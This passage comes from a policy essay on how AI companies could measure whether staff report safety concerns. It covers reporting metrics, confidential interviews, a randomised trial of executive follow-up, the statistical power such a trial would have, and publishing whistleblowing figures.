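AI models could help with the search. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code so it could review one of the company's risk reports. A model with similar access could look for faulty tests, then check whether anyone had mentioned them. Staff might stop asking awkward questions on Slack if they thought the company was also trying to identify who asked them, so the results should leave out names.

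The company should also measure how long a concern takes to get from the person who noticed it to someone who can act. The average time can mislead because it leaves out concerns that never arrive. If six of ten concerns reach the release executive in two days and the other four never reach her, the average is two days. The share that reached her before the release, 60%, is more informative. Someone should also ask each reporter when they first noticed the problem, because a ticket records only when it was written.

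The share of reports that get an answer, not counting automatic acknowledgments, is easier to calculate. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the Compliance team tracks each concern and communicates outcomes where appropriate, so the team should already have much of the data. For AI Safety Concerns, it would first have to choose a deadline.

A rise in the number of reports is easier to interpret if the company knows how serious they are. If the count doubles because staff have started reporting typing errors, the executive hasn't learned much. Someone outside the launch team could grade the seriousness of each report without knowing who sent it. But a larger share of serious reports could mean either that staff have become braver or that the models have become more dangerous, so the company should also grade the problems it finds through its own checks and compare the two sets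 of grades.

One sign of improvement is whether people who have reported once, and so know firsthand what reporting is like, report the next problem they notice. Counting second reports isn't enough to measure this, because many people will never find a second problem and it may be impossible to tell whether two anonymous reports came from the same person. A year after a report, the company could privately ask known reporters whether they have since noticed a problem and not reported it. Asking could also reveal retaliation that came many months after the report. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), all eight companies scored zero on a commitment to watch for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation.

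### Asking staff in confidence

These records omit employees who noticed something and told nobody. An outside reviewer can ask about such cases. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they haven't shared with senior management.

Homewood and colleagues also warn that employees may censor themselves in front of reviewers. Some fear retaliation or doubt that anything will change. Others benefit if the model is released or the company's value rises, and the paper cites an experiment suggesting that groups may be dishonest together when they share the reward. Employees may also worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. A loyal employee with nothing to fear personally might keep quiet to protect the company, because evidence that it knew of a danger and did nothing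 could help someone sue it for negligence.

Homewood and colleagues recommend private, credibly anonymous interviews and a clear explanation of what employees may say. A reviewer could make the interviews safer by interviewing many people chosen at random, so that an invitation doesn't suggest that someone has complained. The company should give staff written permission to talk. OpenAI's staff would have good reason to ask for this before answering, since the company dismissed researchers who had worked with outside safety organisations. For questions that still feel too risky, the reviewer could randomise answers, as the Bangladeshi survey did to protect workers.

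Interviews also depend on people judging their own behaviour correctly. An engineer might sincerely say she always reports problems, having forgotten the three she decided were too small to report. The reviewer will learn more by asking about the last odd test result she saw and what she did next.

### A trial of executive follow-up

Better measures can show that reporting has improved, but not why. To find out, a developer could run a trial of a change it might want to make anyway. For instance, an executive could promise that whenever a team raises a safety concern, she or a deputy will decide what to do within a week and explain the decision at the team's next meeting. If the company has 100 teams of ten people, she could extend the promise to ten more teams each month, in an order drawn by lot.

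Each month, the company compares the teams that have started getting the follow-up with those still waiting. A frightening news story would affect both groups, so it shouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the follow-up. All teams eventually get the follow-up, which makes the lottery easier to accept. This trial would measure what staff reported, while the trials of leaders' visits to hospital wards mostly measured nurses' opinions.

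When leaders start giving reporting visible attention, the company should avoid introducing a new hotline or bonus to the same teams. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) could isolate the effect of press releases from the US workplace safety regulator partly because the policy behind them brought no new rewards or protections for whistleblowers. If an AI developer made all three changes at once and reports went up, it wouldn't know which to keep.

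It also has to decide in advance how to count reports. Each report counts toward the team of the person who made it, not the team that made the mistake, so the engineer's report about the evaluations team counts toward the engineer's team. Anonymous reporters could say only whether their team has started, though even that may help identify them if very few teams have.

Spillover between teams is difficult to avoid. News of the follow-up will reach teams that are still waiting for it, which will make the follow-up look less effective than it is. The company could reduce spillover by having teams that work closely together start in the same month as one cluster, but it would then have fewer independent groups to compare.

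Staff may also behave differently because they know the company is studying them. If they know the executive hopes for more reports, some will file trivial ones to please her. It would help a little to tell everyone that the company is studying how it handles concerns, without revealing what it expects to find. So would running the trial long enough for people to stop thinking about it, and having the reports graded by someone who doesn't know which teams have started.

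Employees can't easily refuse to take part in a study run by their employer, so an outside researcher should hold the individual data and give managers only the overall results. During the trial, the company withholds only the executive's extra attention from the waiting teams. Those teams must keep all their usual channels, and the company must treat a dangerous problem as urgent regardless of who reported it.

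### Planted problems

A company could also create faults deliberately and see who reports them. If it put the wrong version number in 20 test logs and staff reported eight, it would know that they had reported 40% of those faults. This avoids the main difficulty with counts, which is having to estimate how many faults existed.

But someone might rely on a planted false log when deciding whether to release a model. An evaluator could spend a weekend looking for a mistake he never made, or a colleague could blame him for it. The lasting damage may be worse, because once staff know that the company plants problems, an engineer who finds a real mismatch may assume it is another exercise and ignore it.

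A more defensible version would use training exercises that never touch a release, and tell staff beforehand that some contain faults. The company would score the exercise rather than individual staff, and explain all the faults afterwards. This would show whether people recognise a problem and know where to report it, but would show less about whether they would speak up when a launch was at stake. To learn that, the company could review real faults to see who had reported them, which is slower but doesn't deceive anyone.

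### Why one company may be too small

Serious reports through formal channels may be too rare for the trial to detect an effect. In a simplified example, suppose the company compares two groups of 500 staff for six months, one with the executive's follow-up and one still waiting for it. Without the follow-up, each group would be expected to make 5 formal reports. Suppose the follow-up doubles the rate, so the expected numbers are 10 and 5, and 15 reports arrive in total.

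If the follow-up had no effect, each report would be equally likely to come from either group, like the toss of a coin. An exact test asks how often 15 tosses would give a result at least as lopsided as the real one. The chance of 12 or more heads is

(455 + 105 + 15 + 1) ÷ 32,768 = 1.8%

where the numbers in brackets are the ways of getting 12, 13, 14 and 15 heads, and 32,768 is the number of possible sequences. A two-sided test also allows for the opposite result, so the chance doubles to 3.5%, below the usual limit of 5%. With 11 heads it would be 11.8%. The company therefore needs at least 12 of the 15 reports to come from the group with the follow-up.

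Because the follow-up doubles the rate, each report has a two-thirds chance of coming from that group, but 12 or more of the 15 will come from it only about 21% of the time. In the other 79% or so of cases, the company would fail to detect the effect, and an impatient executive might drop the follow-up.

A positive result would also be misleading. The trial can produce one only if it records at least a fourfold difference, such as twelve reports against three, which would overstate the true effect by at least a factor of two.

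The table shows what happens with more reports. It assumes that the expected numbers arrive and that each report is independent of the others.

| What the trial counts | Expected reports without and with follow-up | Needed from the follow-up group | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reports at one developer, which double | 5 and 10 | 12 of 15 | 21% |
| Formal reports at five developers, which double | 25 and 50 | 47 of 75 | 80% |
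| Informal concerns at one developer, which double | 50 and 100 | 88 of 150 | 98% |
| Informal concerns at one developer, which rise by half | 50 and 75 | 74 of 125 | 61% |

Pooling five developers of the same size would give the trial a good chance of detecting a doubling in reports. Each company would draw lots among its own teams, so nobody would have to compare OpenAI's staff with Anthropic's, and an outside researcher would combine the results. The companies would have to agree on what counts as a report and introduce similar follow-up. They might find it hard to agree even on what a safety concern is.

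A single company could count informal concerns on its own. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes a general forum where employees can suggest safety improvements, separate from the company's anonymous reporting channel. Posts on such a forum would be fairly easy to count, but they can increase because people have started posting concerns they used to raise over lunch, without raising any more than before. Interviewing a sample of employees in both groups would help the company check for this.

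Reports also aren't independent of one another. One faulty test might prompt five people in the same team to complain, which is much weaker evidence than five people finding different faults. The trial should count distinct problems and allow for some teams reporting more than others, so it would probably need more reports than the table suggests. A company working alone would do better to use the share of independently found problems as its main measure, if its checks find enough of them.

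### What companies could publish

AIWI says a company has "Level 2" transparency when it publishes figures on the use and results of its reporting system. No leading AI developer is known to have reached this level. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a campaign statement, noted that none of the major AI companies published outcome data, although many companies in other industries do. In December 2025, Transformer reported that OpenAI had not committed to publishing such statistics. According to AIWI, the policy OpenAI released the following month contained no performance indicators and did not promise regular reports to the board, employees or the public. Anthropic has promised to monitor its reporting channel, but AIWI had no details of what it would measure.

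OpenAI and Anthropic already release figures on other sensitive subjects on a schedule, so doing the same for internal safety reports would not be a new practice for either company. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026, and 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation cases. Anthropic's *System trust reporting* page links to reports on content moderation and the handling of complaints.

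Figures about staff need more care because the numbers are small. Suppose a company announces that it received five formal reports in six months and that one of them delayed a release. If the company delayed only one release in that time, everyone who worked on that release can guess which report caused the delay, and perhaps who made the report. Monthly updates would make this worse, because readers could subtract one month's total from the next.

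It would be safer for the company to publish one yearly total for all its staff, with "fewer than ten" in place of small numbers. It could also publish the share of reports that received a reasoned answer within its deadline and the share of independently found problems that staff had already reported. If there were only a few retaliation complaints, it could combine several years of them. Homewood and colleagues suggest giving different audiences different amounts of detail. An outside reviewer could see the individual cases, with names removed, and state publicly whether the totals were accurate.

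Some companies will worry that journalists will treat a high number of safety concerns as a scandal. They could reduce this risk by publishing their numbers together and explaining why a low number can be worse. A company with several thousand employees and no reported concerns should face the most questions.
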